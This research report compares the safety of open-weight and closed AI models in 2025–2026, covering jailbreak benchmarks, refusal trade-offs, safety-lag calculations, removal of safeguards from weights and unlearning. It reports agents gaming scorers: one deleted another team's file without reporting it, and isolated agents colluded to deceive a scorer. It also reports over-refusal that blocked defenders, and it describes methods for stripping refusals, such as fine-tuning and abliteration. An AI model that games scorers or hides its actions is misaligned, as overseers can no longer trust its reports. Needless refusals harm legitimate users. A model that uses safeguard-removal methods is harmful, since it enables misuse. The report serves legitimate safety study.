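Openness itself seems to have some effect on safeguards. Davies reported that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. In Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which the security company Superagent carried out, Claude Opus 4.8 did better than all three open-weight models, including the American Nemotron. Its lead was especially clear against attacks that adapted to the model's replies. Ubicloud attributes part of the gap to what the models exposed in their thinking traces, the reasoning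 a model writes before its answer. A closed service can hide or screen this reasoning, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can read all of it, including any harmful detail that the final answer leaves out.

The developer is still the best single explanation for differences in safeguards, mostly because some developers have put far more effort into them than others. Davies found that capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in models' resistance to jailbreaks, and attributed the improvements to engineering investment. Effort also explains why one company's model can be strong in one field and weak in another. Expert-made combinations produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5, but Grok 4.5 did about as badly as Grok 4.3 or worse in the other four fields. The UK researchers needed five hours to get help with biological misuse from models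 that gave other harmful content in ten minutes.

At release, the best-protected closed models have stronger safeguards than most open-weight models. Much of this gap would disappear if open-weight developers trained refusals as carefully as Anthropic does, but part of it would remain because closed developers can also rely on filters and hidden reasoning.

### When refusing is the mistake

These comparisons all treat refusals as good, but security workers have reason to object. An AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company tried to analyse the logs with closed models, which meant submitting large volumes of real attack commands and exploit code. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish defenders from attackers. Hugging Face instead used GLM-5.2 on its own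 machines, which also kept the attacker's data and the credentials it mentioned in-house. *when guardrails go wrong* cites the case as an example of misplaced refusals but accepts that models should refuse requests for clearly criminal acts.

Legitimate requests outnumber malicious ones on most services, so even an accurate filter can block more legitimate requests than malicious ones. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 requests involving attack code are malicious, and that a filter blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 5% of the others. It blocks 95 malicious requests and 495 legitimate ones. A test that contains only malicious requests would score this filter at 95% without measuring how often it blocks defenders.

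Artificial Analysis designed its Safety Index to account for refusals of harmless requests. It gives each model harmful and harmless requests of the same type, then takes a weighted average of the share of harmful requests the model refuses and the share of harmless ones it answers. If the index counted only refusals of harmful requests, a model that refused everything would get the highest score. Those refusals still carry more weight, because the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns.

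When a combined score covers both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, the importance given to each can change which model ranks higher. Suppose a cautious model refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 70% of harmless ones, while a permissive model refuses 85% and answers 99%. If the two rates count equally, the permissive model scores 92 and the cautious model 84. If refusals count three times as much, the cautious model scores 91 and the permissive model 88.5. Since developers of closed models have tended to build the more cautious models, emphasizing refusals will usually make the safety gap at release look larger.

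appliedscientific, which publishes a table of refusals in biology, reports how often models refused outright:

| Model | Weights | Harmless questions refused | Dual-use questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 33% | 100% |
| Grok 4.20 | closed | 3% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 4% | 17% |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | open | 0% | 18% |
| GLM-5 | open | 0% | 9% |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored perfectly on dual-use questions but refused one in three harmless ones. The table ranks models by their rate of correct refusals minus their rate of mistaken ones, which puts GLM-5 slightly above Claude. GLM-5 scores 0.73 on this measure but would score only 0.09 if only outright refusals counted, so the ranking must also give credit for milder responses, such as partial answers. Grok 4.20's figures suggest that a model can refuse most dual-use questions without refusing many harmless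 ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, though closed, refuses about as rarely as Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron.

The objection applies most strongly to exploit development, where the same work can serve a defender or an attacker. So neither GLM-5.2's failure to refuse CAISI's ten exploit tasks nor the hacking half of SaferAI's result proves that safeguards are poor. The objection applies much less to CAISI's 30 requests, which stated a malicious purpose, or to FAR.AI's tests. Outside experts reviewed half of FAR.AI's requests to remove those with a plausible innocent use, though they agreed less often about chemistry and explosives. The Safety Index largely avoids the problem by leaving out requests with a legitimate use, so it can't settle how a model should handle exploit work.

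Safety researchers run into the same refusals. Timm and colleagues used three open-weight models to help rate their test requests because closed models often refused. They also used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro to draft the requests.

Closed developers can reduce the conflict by giving vetted customers a less restricted version, as they did for CAISI's capability tests. This helps people who arranged access in advance, but not a company that discovers a break-in overnight and needs help by morning. Open-weight developers can't set different restrictions for different users. If Z.ai had trained GLM-5.2 to refuse anything involving exploit code, Hugging Face would have met the same obstacle, at least until somebody fine-tuned the refusals away.

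## Are open-weight models' safety scores catching up over time?

There is no good evidence that open-weight models' safety scores are steadily catching up. At the end of 2026, open-weight models cheat on their tasks less often than some closed models, but they are much easier to hijack than the best closed models. A lag in months is also much harder to calculate for safety than for capability, because few organisations have run the same safety test on several generations of both kinds of model.

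### Gray Swan's record of 78 models

The largest public attempt to do this is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the testing company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It has reports on 78 models and results from 17 benchmarks, whose questions Gray Swan keeps private so that developers can't train on them. Two of the benchmarks, which cover 54 models each, measure the chance that a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons, so lower scores are better. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scores 1.4% on chemical misuse and 2.9% on biological misuse. Google's Gemini 4 Neon, whose report came out a day later, scores 5.7% on chemical misuse, about four times as high.

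Another benchmark measures how often 20 models working as agents cheat by reward hacking, which means satisfying the scoring system without doing the job properly. Gray Swan runs each model through 25 scenarios and repeats every variant five times. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

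Such behaviour can also harm people outside the task. The break-in at Hugging Face in July began when OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

Open-weight developers have a commercial reason to reduce cheating even if they care little about misuse, because almost nobody wants an agent that cheats on its own user's tasks. Their customers also have no reason to undo the improvement, whereas someone who wants help with a weapon benefits from weak misuse safeguards and may try to remove them.

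### Do open models fare worst?

Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, gave the news of the tracker a headline that ended "With Open Models Faring Worst". This is right for some of Gray Swan's tests and wrong for cheating:

| Test | Best closed model | Open-weight models | Worst model overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating on tasks | GPT-6.2 Astra, 0.8% | four models, 16.6% to 44.1% | Gemini 3.8 Flash (closed), 62.8% |
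| Hijacking, over 15 attacks | Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% | Kimi K3.1 Pro, 64.7% | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open), 94.3% |
| November jailbreak contest, per attempt | GPT-6.1 Terra, 0.3% | | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (open), 11.4% |

All four open-weight models cheated less often than two closed ones, Gemini 3.8 Flash and xAI's Grok 4.7, which cheated in 50.9% of runs. The best of the four, at 16.6%, was close to Claude Opus 5 at 14.1% and slightly better than Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%. With only 25 scenarios, differences that small mean little. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% around Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%.

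The hijacking results fit the headline much better. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (East Money, 2026) reports that open-weight models did markedly worse than closed ones, with Claude models close behind the two best Gemini models. GLM-5.2 had resisted every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried in July, so open-weight models don't always fail at this. CAISI and Gray Swan used different attacks, and many of Gray Swan's come from people competing for prize money.

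In the latest of those competitions, from 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break the models' safeguards. About 2.8% of the attempts succeeded, and roughly a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest of the 24 ranked models to break, even though Gray Swan, which sells private tests to AI developers, is working with Nvidia on 12 more benchmarks.

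The cheating scores also suggest that closed models are improving quickly. Anthropic's rate fell from 14.1% with Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% with Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, a large improvement on Gemini 3.8 Flash, although part of that difference may be because Flash models are smaller. An open-weight developer could therefore improve considerably and still fall further behind the best closed models.

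### Working out a safety lag

The method used for capability lags can be applied to safety:

safety lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model that scored at least as well on the same test

The calculation needs scores for many old closed models. If a test includes only a few of them, an earlier closed model that nobody tested might have done just as well. The result is then only a minimum. Three open-weight models with results on different tests show how much this matters:

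| Open-weight model | Test | Earliest closed model known to score at least as well | Safety lag | Capability lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL (September 2025) | jailbreaks in text | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | unknown | not calculated |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | F5 Labs' security score | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | at least 1.5 months | 3.4 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | Gray Swan's hijacking test | Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | at least 12 days | 64 days |

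The Qwen3-VL result comes from *A Safety Report* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Every closed language model they tested was newer than Qwen3-VL, so the formula gives a lag of minus two months. A negative lag would mean the open-weight model was ahead, but Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both resisted jailbreaks better than Qwen3-VL did. The lag would be meaningful only if the test included an older closed model.

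GPT-5.5 scored more than 30 points higher than GLM-5.2 on F5 Labs' scale, so a weaker closed model had probably reached GLM-5.2's score before GPT-5.5, which would make the true lag longer than the minimum. Kimi K3.1 Pro's true lag is probably also longer than its minimum of 12 days. That minimum is the time between Kimi's announcement, when Gemini 4 Argon was already available, and the release of Kimi's weights. If the Claude models that did nearly as well as Gemini include Fable 5.1, the minimum rises to 64 days, the same as Kimi's capability lag.

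These minimums are too loose to show whether open-weight models trail further in safety than in capability. The cheating scores don't help, because Faisal doesn't name the four open-weight models, so we can't match their scores to release dates. Even with complete data, a lag in safety would be harder to measure than a lag in capability. The best capability score among closed models rises over time, and most leading developers reach a given level within months of one another. Safety varies much more between developers, so an old model from one company can be safer than a new model from another.

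*Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* (2025) reports that, in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, attacks succeeded 2% of the time against Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025. Many newer closed models would probably do worse. If an open-weight model reached 2% in December 2026, its safety lag would be about 19 months, even if it were safer than half the closed models on sale. The lag might be zero if it were measured only against Grok.

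A more useful measure may be how long the best closed score has gone unmatched by open-weight models. On cheating, no open-weight model in the tracker has matched Claude Opus 5, let alone GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's report dates only from 17 November, so it is far too early to say its score has gone unmatched for long.

### Concordia AI's monitoring in 2025

Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, started a similar record a year earlier. Its first report, for the third quarter of 2025, covered models from 15 developers and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control over AI systems. Concordia AI scored each model's capability and safety for each kind of risk and combined the two scores into a Risk Index, which rises when a model becomes more capable or less safe.

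Concordia AI found that open-weight and closed models had broadly similar scores for both capability and safety, except in biology, where open-weight models scored notably lower. This seems to conflict with the direct comparisons from 2026, in which the best closed models refused more reliably. But those comparisons mostly set a leading open-weight model against Claude or GPT, whereas Concordia AI looked across the whole field, including closed models with poor safeguards. On a test with 31 jailbreak methods, only the Claude and GPT families consistently scored above 80 out of 100, so much of the closed models' advantage might disappear without those two families.

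Concordia AI also found that reasoning models were far more capable than other models but only about as safe. Over a year, the highest Risk Index rose by 31% for cyberattacks, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. Developers of both open-weight and closed models had adopted reasoning by then, so this increase in risk is weak evidence about the gap between them.

The best sign that open-weight models are catching up comes from individual developers' results. The Risk Index for DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models rose at first, then fell for cyberattacks, biology and chemistry. These models were not becoming less capable overall, so better safeguards are the most likely explanation. GPT and Claude models stayed at low risk throughout, so DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax were narrowing the gap for at least part of 2025.

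MiniMax's later results suggest that such progress may not last, or may not extend to agents. In Arena's December 2026 test, its M3.1 Flash carried out about five times as many harmful requests as Kimi K3.1 Pro. MiniMax's safeguards may not have become weaker, since Concordia AI and Arena used different requests, but the safeguards were clearly poor by the standards of other open-weight models.

### American government assessments since September 2025

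CAISI evaluated DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and has since assessed several newer Chinese open-weight models. These assessments could show a trend, but CAISI hasn't measured the same things each time. Its GLM-5.2 assessment in July 2026 covered refusals, jailbreaks and hijacking. Later that month, the UK AISI and CAISI did a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability.

TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that, in that study, Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out attacks. GLM-5.2 had not refused exploit tasks either, so there is no sign of change between the two models.

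GLM-5.2's results on biology questions and jailbreaks are a little more encouraging. It did better than the other Chinese models that CAISI tested alongside it under the same conditions. But the models came from different companies, so the difference could reflect Z.ai's choices rather than a general improvement among open-weight developers. Comparing successive models from one developer would give better evidence, and the clearest such comparison available shows no progress. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* reported in May 2026 that a publicly known jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model still worked, unchanged, on DeepSeek V4-Pro.

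### What can create or hide a trend

A gap between two models can look small or large depending on how many attempts the tester allows. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, then:

chance of at least one success in n attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^n

The rates from Gray Swan's November contest show the effect:

| Attempts | GPT-6.1 Terra (0.3% each) | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (11.4% each) | Gap |
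|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 11.4% | 11 points |
| 20 | 5.8% | 91.1% | 85 points |
| 1,000 | 95.0% | 100% | 5 points |

Real attempts aren't independent, as Arena's repeated runs showed, so the true figures for 20 and 1,000 attempts are probably lower. Still, an organisation that moved from one attempt to 20 would report a much wider gap even if the models hadn't changed.

Comparing results from different tests can be just as misleading. In 2025, *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models* found attack success rates from 2% for the closed Claude Opus 4 to 96% for Mistral Small, whose developer publishes the weights of its small models. That is a gap of 94 points. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, the gap between the hardest and easiest models to break was 11 points. Plotting the two gaps together would suggest that open-weight models had almost caught up, but most of the apparent change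 could come from differences between the tests.

Two tests of the same behaviour can give very different results. Concordia AI tested models on two sets of harmful biology questions. On one set, 40% of models refused more than 80% of the questions, but on the other only 15% did. If someone used the easier set one year and the harder one the next, safeguards would appear to have weakened sharply even if the models hadn't changed.

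The choice of attacks has a similar effect. In *Quantifying CBRN Risk in Frontier Models*, direct requests succeeded 33.8% of the time and one well-known jailbreak 86.0%. Ma and colleagues found that Qwen3-VL trailed GPT-5.2 by 11 points on ordinary safety questions (80.2% to 91.6%) and by 21 points under attack (33.4% to 54.3%). On questions that combined text and images, Qwen3-VL was slightly ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, both with and without attacks. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), the open-weight Kimi model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, which on its own would put it level with almost any closed model, but with up to 99.4% under attack.

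New attacks also make old scores out of date. A closed model that withstood every known jailbreak in 2025 might fail against those of late 2026. If testers use the newer attacks only on newer models, safety will appear to fall, or a real improvement won't show in the scores. Gray Swan's hijacking test is already in its second version, so its scores can show a trend only if Gray Swan reruns the older models on each new version.

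Better filters can widen the measured safety gap even if neither side changes how it trains its models to refuse. If Anthropic or OpenAI improves a classifier on its public service, the service scores higher on safety tests even if the model is the same. Open-weight models tested without filters don't get this improvement.

Agarwal (2026), in *Kimi K3 Safety Audit*, tested Kimi K3 on Moonshot's service, with its filter and with reasoning switched on, and on another company's servers, without a filter and with reasoning switched off. This shows how a model's safety can depend on where people use it, but it can't isolate the filter's effect because the host and reasoning setting also changed.

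Safety scores can also miss harmful output when testers grade only part of what a model writes. Ubicloud found that standard benchmarks grade only the final answer, so a model passes if it refuses there after writing the dangerous details in its reasoning. As more open-weight models write out their reasoning, their benchmark scores could improve while people who run the weights can read just as much harmful material as before.

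Safety scores may also rise because models become more capable. A better model may recognise a disguised harmful request that a weaker one misunderstands, or finish a task honestly where a weaker one would have to cheat. Suppose that safety scores rise with capability by two points a month for both open-weight and closed models, and that open-weight models are four months behind in capability. They would then be eight points behind in safety even if their developers put as much work into safeguards as closed-model developers do. It would be better to compare each open-weight model with closed models of about the same capability, as well as with the latest ones.

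A test that counts refusals can also miss safety improvements, because it counts a model that tries to help and fails as compliant. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. A refusal test would miss this improvement. A test that counts only useful harmful answers can make a very weak model look safe, because the model lacks the ability to produce them. Testers can distinguish inability from refusal by reporting ability and refusals separately, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2.

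Agarwal's audit tested Kimi K3 alongside GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, under the same protocol and during the same period, which would make most of these problems easier to spot. If a later audit retested the three comparison models and their scores had changed, the cause would have to be the test or the services, since DeepSeek V4-Pro's downloaded weights can't change. An open-weight model is therefore a good reference point for tracking safety, as long as the tester keeps the same copy and runs it with the same settings.

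## What is left of the safeguards once anyone can change the weights?

Someone who has a model's weights can remove almost all of its learned tendency to refuse. Researchers have shown this on models with half a billion to a trillion parameters. The modified model usually has about as much knowledge as before, so the danger it poses depends mostly on its capability. Tests of the model as released can miss this danger almost entirely.

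### Refusal leaves the knowledge in place

A language model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the text of a huge collection of documents. It learns to refuse harmful requests later, from a much smaller amount of training on such requests. This later training changes which reply the model is likely to give, but does little to erase what it has learned about viruses or software flaws.

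People who have the weights can undo a model's safety training by training it a little further. They can also edit the weights directly to suppress the internal signal that leads to a refusal, a method often called abliteration that needs no further training. Neither method has to cost much. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model for under $200 of computing.

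Refusals can also weaken by accident. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to answer harmful requests, with minimal loss of ability. A hospital that adapts an open-weight model to its own medical notes might weaken the model's refusals without noticing.

### Why the removal gap grows with model size

Dombrowski and colleagues measured the removal gap in ten models, five from the Llama 3 family (1 to 405 billion parameters) and five from Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). To estimate dangerous knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking. They counted the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so a refusal couldn't hide dangerous knowledge. To measure compliance, they wrote 1,111 openly harmful questions with the help of another model. They ran both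 tests before and after removing the safeguards.

As released, most of the Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful biology questions. After their safeguards were removed, they complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed their accuracy, which ranged from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest.

Effective dangerous capability is accuracy multiplied by compliance, so the removal gap grows as models become more accurate. Suppose the safeguards are equally effective on both models, which comply with 5% of harmful requests as released and 95% once the safeguards are removed. The small model's effective dangerous capability rises from 0.03 to 0.52, a gap of about 0.50, while the large model's rises from 0.04 to 0.81, a gap of about 0.77.

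The formula probably understates the growth. Guessing scores 25% on questions with four options, so the small model is 30 points above chance and the large one 60. The test also has a ceiling, so a 2026 model that gets nearly every question right can't score much higher than Llama 3.1 405B, even if it would be far more useful to someone planning an attack.

Other limits could make the gap look too large. The knowledge questions are harmless, and a model that answers them well may still give poor help with a real weapon. Removing the safeguards can also damage a model. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to ordinary trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, though by less in larger models. Editing the weights directly caused almost no such drop, but Dombrowski and colleagues didn't test that method on the 405-billion-parameter model, which was too large for their equipment.

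The effective dangerous capability of models that still had their safeguards stayed roughly flat from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, because refusal improved along with knowledge. It kept rising in models whose safeguards had been stripped, so someone who tested only the released versions would have missed the increase.

Open-weight developers can therefore narrow the release gap by training better refusals without making a copy stripped of its safeguards any less dangerous. By contrast, Llama 3.3 70B as released complied with harmful requests much more often than the other Llama models, which made its measured removal gap smaller but did not make it any safer.

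### What the 2026 measurements cover

Hossain and colleagues tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, searching for the most damaging settings for each combination of model and attack. They counted only results that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by at most 10%, because careless tampering can make a model much less capable. Without that limit, one version of Qwen3-8B became very compliant, but its accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

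Each reply to a harmful request received a score from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing it was. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. Some of the 21 models had little protection to lose. These include base versions, which haven't had the later training that usually teaches refusal, and Mistral-7B-Instruct, which scored 0.64 before any tampering.

University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 as leading models, but none has more than about 8 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Hossain and colleagues also ran smaller experiments on two larger models and found that size gave no protection up to 70 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, compared with 0.81 and 0.83 for their 8-billion-parameter relatives under the same kind of attack.

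*Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, reports tests of newer models by Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley runs. The team sent requests for help with terrorism to 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed, and graded nearly 2,500 replies. It used no jailbreaks and asked each question only once. The models fully refused 57% of the time, and about a third of the replies gave real help beyond what a web search would have found. When the team changed only the stated reason for a request, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%.

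Two of the 27 models were versions whose safeguards outsiders had removed before posting them for anyone to download. They complied with 89% and 100% of the requests. Across all the models, 43% of replies weren't full refusals, and these two account for about 7 of those 43 percentage points if every model answered the same number of prompts. Among the models with their safeguards on, the safest were the closed Claude and the open-weight Falcon3, from Abu Dhabi, so the pilot found no simple divide between open and closed models at release.

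Hadley concludes that guardrails are "probably removable for all open-weight models". Two models with their guardrails removed can't establish that, and most of the support comes from earlier research, including experiments like those described above. The evidence is strong for models up to the size of Llama 3.1 405B. For the largest models, Hadley cites a 2026 study that removed refusals from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2, but warns that removal at that scale is uncertain and can make a model worse. In July, Hadley wrote that nobody outside Moonshot could say how Kimi K3 would respond.

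Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 already attempt hacking tasks as released, according to reports from UK AISI and CAISI and from The Next Web, so removing their safeguards against hacking might make almost no difference. Refusals matter more in biology and chemistry, where developers have trained them more thoroughly.

### What OpenAI learned by training gpt-oss for harm

Before releasing a model, a developer can test how it behaves with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b in 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) explain that developers usually estimate harm by counting how often the released model refuses unsafe requests, but a determined attacker may modify the model first. They assumed an attacker with machine-learning expertise, good data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain gpt-oss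 but couldn't build a comparable model from scratch.

The team trained the model to comply with unsafe requests until it refused almost none, and its general ability held up. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and separately in hacking. This goes further than Dombrowski and colleagues' measurement of the removal gap because it allows for an attacker who adds new skills as well as removing refusals.

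On a test that asks for long written answers about creating biological threats, human experts score about 20%. The released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused every question, while the retrained model scored higher than the experts. A developer who tested only the released version would have learned that the refusals worked, but not what the model could do without them.

The comparison with other models was more reassuring. OpenAI used its closed o3 model as one reference point because it had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's own biology tests, by one point, and did worse on the rest. It also remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. In tests run with the nonprofit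 SecureBio, it performed about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek's open-weight R1-0528 with browsing.

Training gpt-oss for hacking achieved little. The original model had never refused the hacking tasks, so training had no refusals to remove, and most of the model's failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed a simulated network attack without hints.

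OpenAI's conclusion that releasing gpt-oss would add little risk beyond that of existing open-weight models is probably cautious. Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain those other models, so they underestimated what an attacker could get from them and probably overstated how much gpt-oss added. The absolute level of danger is less certain, because their training data was fairly small and their tools were simple. A better-equipped attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss.

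METR (2025) reviewed the method before release and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI adopted nine. OpenAI said it had set its biology thresholds in advance but didn't share them with METR, so outsiders can't check how close the retrained model came to the "High" level. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its review, though METR says this didn't change its conclusions.

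The result is a poor guide to the open-weight models of late 2026 because it depended heavily on gpt-oss remaining weaker than o3 even after retraining. By April 2026, Kimi K2.6 scored higher on Epoch AI's general index than GPT-5, a newer model than o3. A developer that ran the same test on a leading open-weight model today would start with a much more capable one.

### Have other developers repeated the test?

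Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would use their method, but there is little sign that they have. Hadley knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published an attempt to strip its own safeguards. Hadley overlooked gpt-oss, but the remark still suggests that the practice hadn't spread in the following year. In August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) still listed deliberately retraining models for harm before release as a research priority.

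Moonshot has published a related comparison for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Maier reports that a version trained with no security data removed solved 90.5% of the company's exploit tasks, while the released version solved 81.0%. The comparison is useful because it measures ability instead of refusals. It shows how much ability the company removed during training, but not how easily an attacker could restore it.

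Without such a test, a developer has to leave a safety margin. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced person could extract through fine-tuning. The same score on the released version should therefore cause more concern for an open-weight model than for a closed one. The framework's reasoning is sound, but it doesn't specify how large the margin should be. The biology score that rose from zero to above expert level suggests that no fixed margin would be safe if the released model's score mostly reflects refusals.

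### Closed models fail too

Defenders of open weights can reply that closed models' safeguards also break, since the UK institute and FAR.AI found jailbreaks in them. Sirisha Rambhatla, who worked on TamperBench, says the weaknesses it found may not be unique to open models.

Some closed developers sell fine-tuning, which lets customers weaken a model's refusals without having its weights. Hadley describes a case in which ten examples and a few dollars of fine-tuning removed the safety behaviour from a commercial model. Safeguards can therefore be removed from closed models too, and removing them from open-weight models isn't always cheaper.

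The difference is clearer in what happens afterwards:

| | Jailbreak of a closed model | Fine-tuning through a closed service | Removal from open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cost** | under $300 to more than $14,000 in FAR.AI's tests | a few dollars in an early case | under $200 for a 70-billion-parameter model, plus hardware to run it |
| **Persistence** | until the developer blocks it | until the developer withdraws the altered model | as long as anyone keeps a copy |
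| **Detection** | the developer can search its logs | the developer can inspect the data and the altered model | the developer can't see private use |
| **Repair** | one change can protect every user | the developer can tighten its checks for all customers | a new version leaves old copies unchanged |

Cost is the weakest reason to treat the two failures differently, because a person with one harmful question may spend less jailbreaking a poorly protected closed model than running a very large open-weight one.

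Jailbreaking a closed model can cost more over time because the developer can block each jailbreak. Suppose a jailbreak costs $300 to find and the developer blocks it after a month. A year of access would cost $3,600, and the person might need a new account each time. With open weights, one person can remove the safeguards once and everyone else can download the result. Hadley reports that people have removed the safeguards from large open-weight models within days of release, and that the altered copies circulate on the same public sites as the originals.

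Detection on closed services misses many attacks. *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) describes an AI agent that audits models after customers have fine-tuned them. In tests on eight kinds of attack that basic checks of the training data had missed, the agent caught 56.2% of the harmful models and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones. An attacker would still get through almost half the time. But the company would have a record of the customer and could run a better audit later, whereas nobody can audit a model that someone has altered on their own computer.

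The reply fails most clearly on repair. A closed developer may neglect its safeguards for months, during which its users can do much the same harm as people with an equally capable model whose safeguards have been removed. If Grok will help with a dangerous task, releasing an open-weight model that can do no more than Grok may add little risk at first. That changes once xAI fixes Grok, because the open-weight copies will still be available.

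## Can protection be built into the weights so that it lasts?

Lasting protection can be built into the weights only to some extent. A developer who keeps dangerous facts out of a model's training data from the start can make them much harder to add later. Methods that developers apply after training have mostly failed when outsiders attacked them. The best results come from models with at most 6.9 billion parameters and from factual subjects such as biology and medicine. In the largest published attempt, Moonshot tried to limit the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, but most of it remained.

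### Removing knowledge from a finished model

Refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, so researchers have tried to remove that knowledge, an approach called unlearning. The developer starts with a finished model and two collections of text, one on the subject to remove and one on subjects to keep. The developer then trains the model further to disrupt how it handles the unwanted subject while changing everything else as little as possible.

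Two widely used methods change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) pushes the activations for the unwanted subject towards a random direction. Circuit breaking turns them at right angles to their original direction, which is meant to scramble the information they carried. After either treatment, the model does badly on questions about the subject even when it does not refuse to answer.

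This kind of unlearning is easy to undo. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) took a model protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned it on general text unrelated to biology. The protection against biology questions quickly stopped working. An attacker therefore needs no dangerous material to remove the protection, and fine-tuning can also remove it by accident, just as it can remove refusals.

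### Training against simulated attacks

Tamper-resistant training tries to prepare the weights for an attack. In a typical version, the developer makes a temporary copy of the model and fine-tunes it on harmful text, as an attacker would. The developer then adjusts the original model so that the same attack would achieve less, and repeats the cycle many times. Training on ordinary text in between is supposed to preserve the model's general ability. The best-known method is TAR, from Tamirisa and colleagues. Latent adversarial training is similar but disturbs the model's activations instead of fine-tuning a copy.

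The papers that introduced such defences often reported that the defences withstood thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked the same defences, the best withstood only several hundred steps of fine-tuning. Part of that difference may come from the units, because each step uses a batch of examples. At 16 examples per step, 10,000 examples amount to 625 steps.

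Units are only part of the explanation, because a defence that holds against one attack can fail against another. Developers usually train against a narrow set of simulated attacks, and a real attacker can use a different one. Two outside groups found that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly and also made models less fluent and less capable on unrelated tasks. O'Brien and colleagues left TAR out of their comparison because it was expensive and delicate to run.

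Casper and colleagues say post-training methods may have a fundamental limit, because a model's knowledge is hard to remove once training has spread it through the weights. They also suggest running tamper-resistance methods for longer, or during pretraining.

### Leaving the material out from the start

If a model never learned something, an attacker has to teach it rather than uncover it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models differed mainly in how strictly the team had filtered the training data for biology that could help someone make a weapon. The team measured the result with public, fairly harmless questions on weapons-related subjects such as virology.

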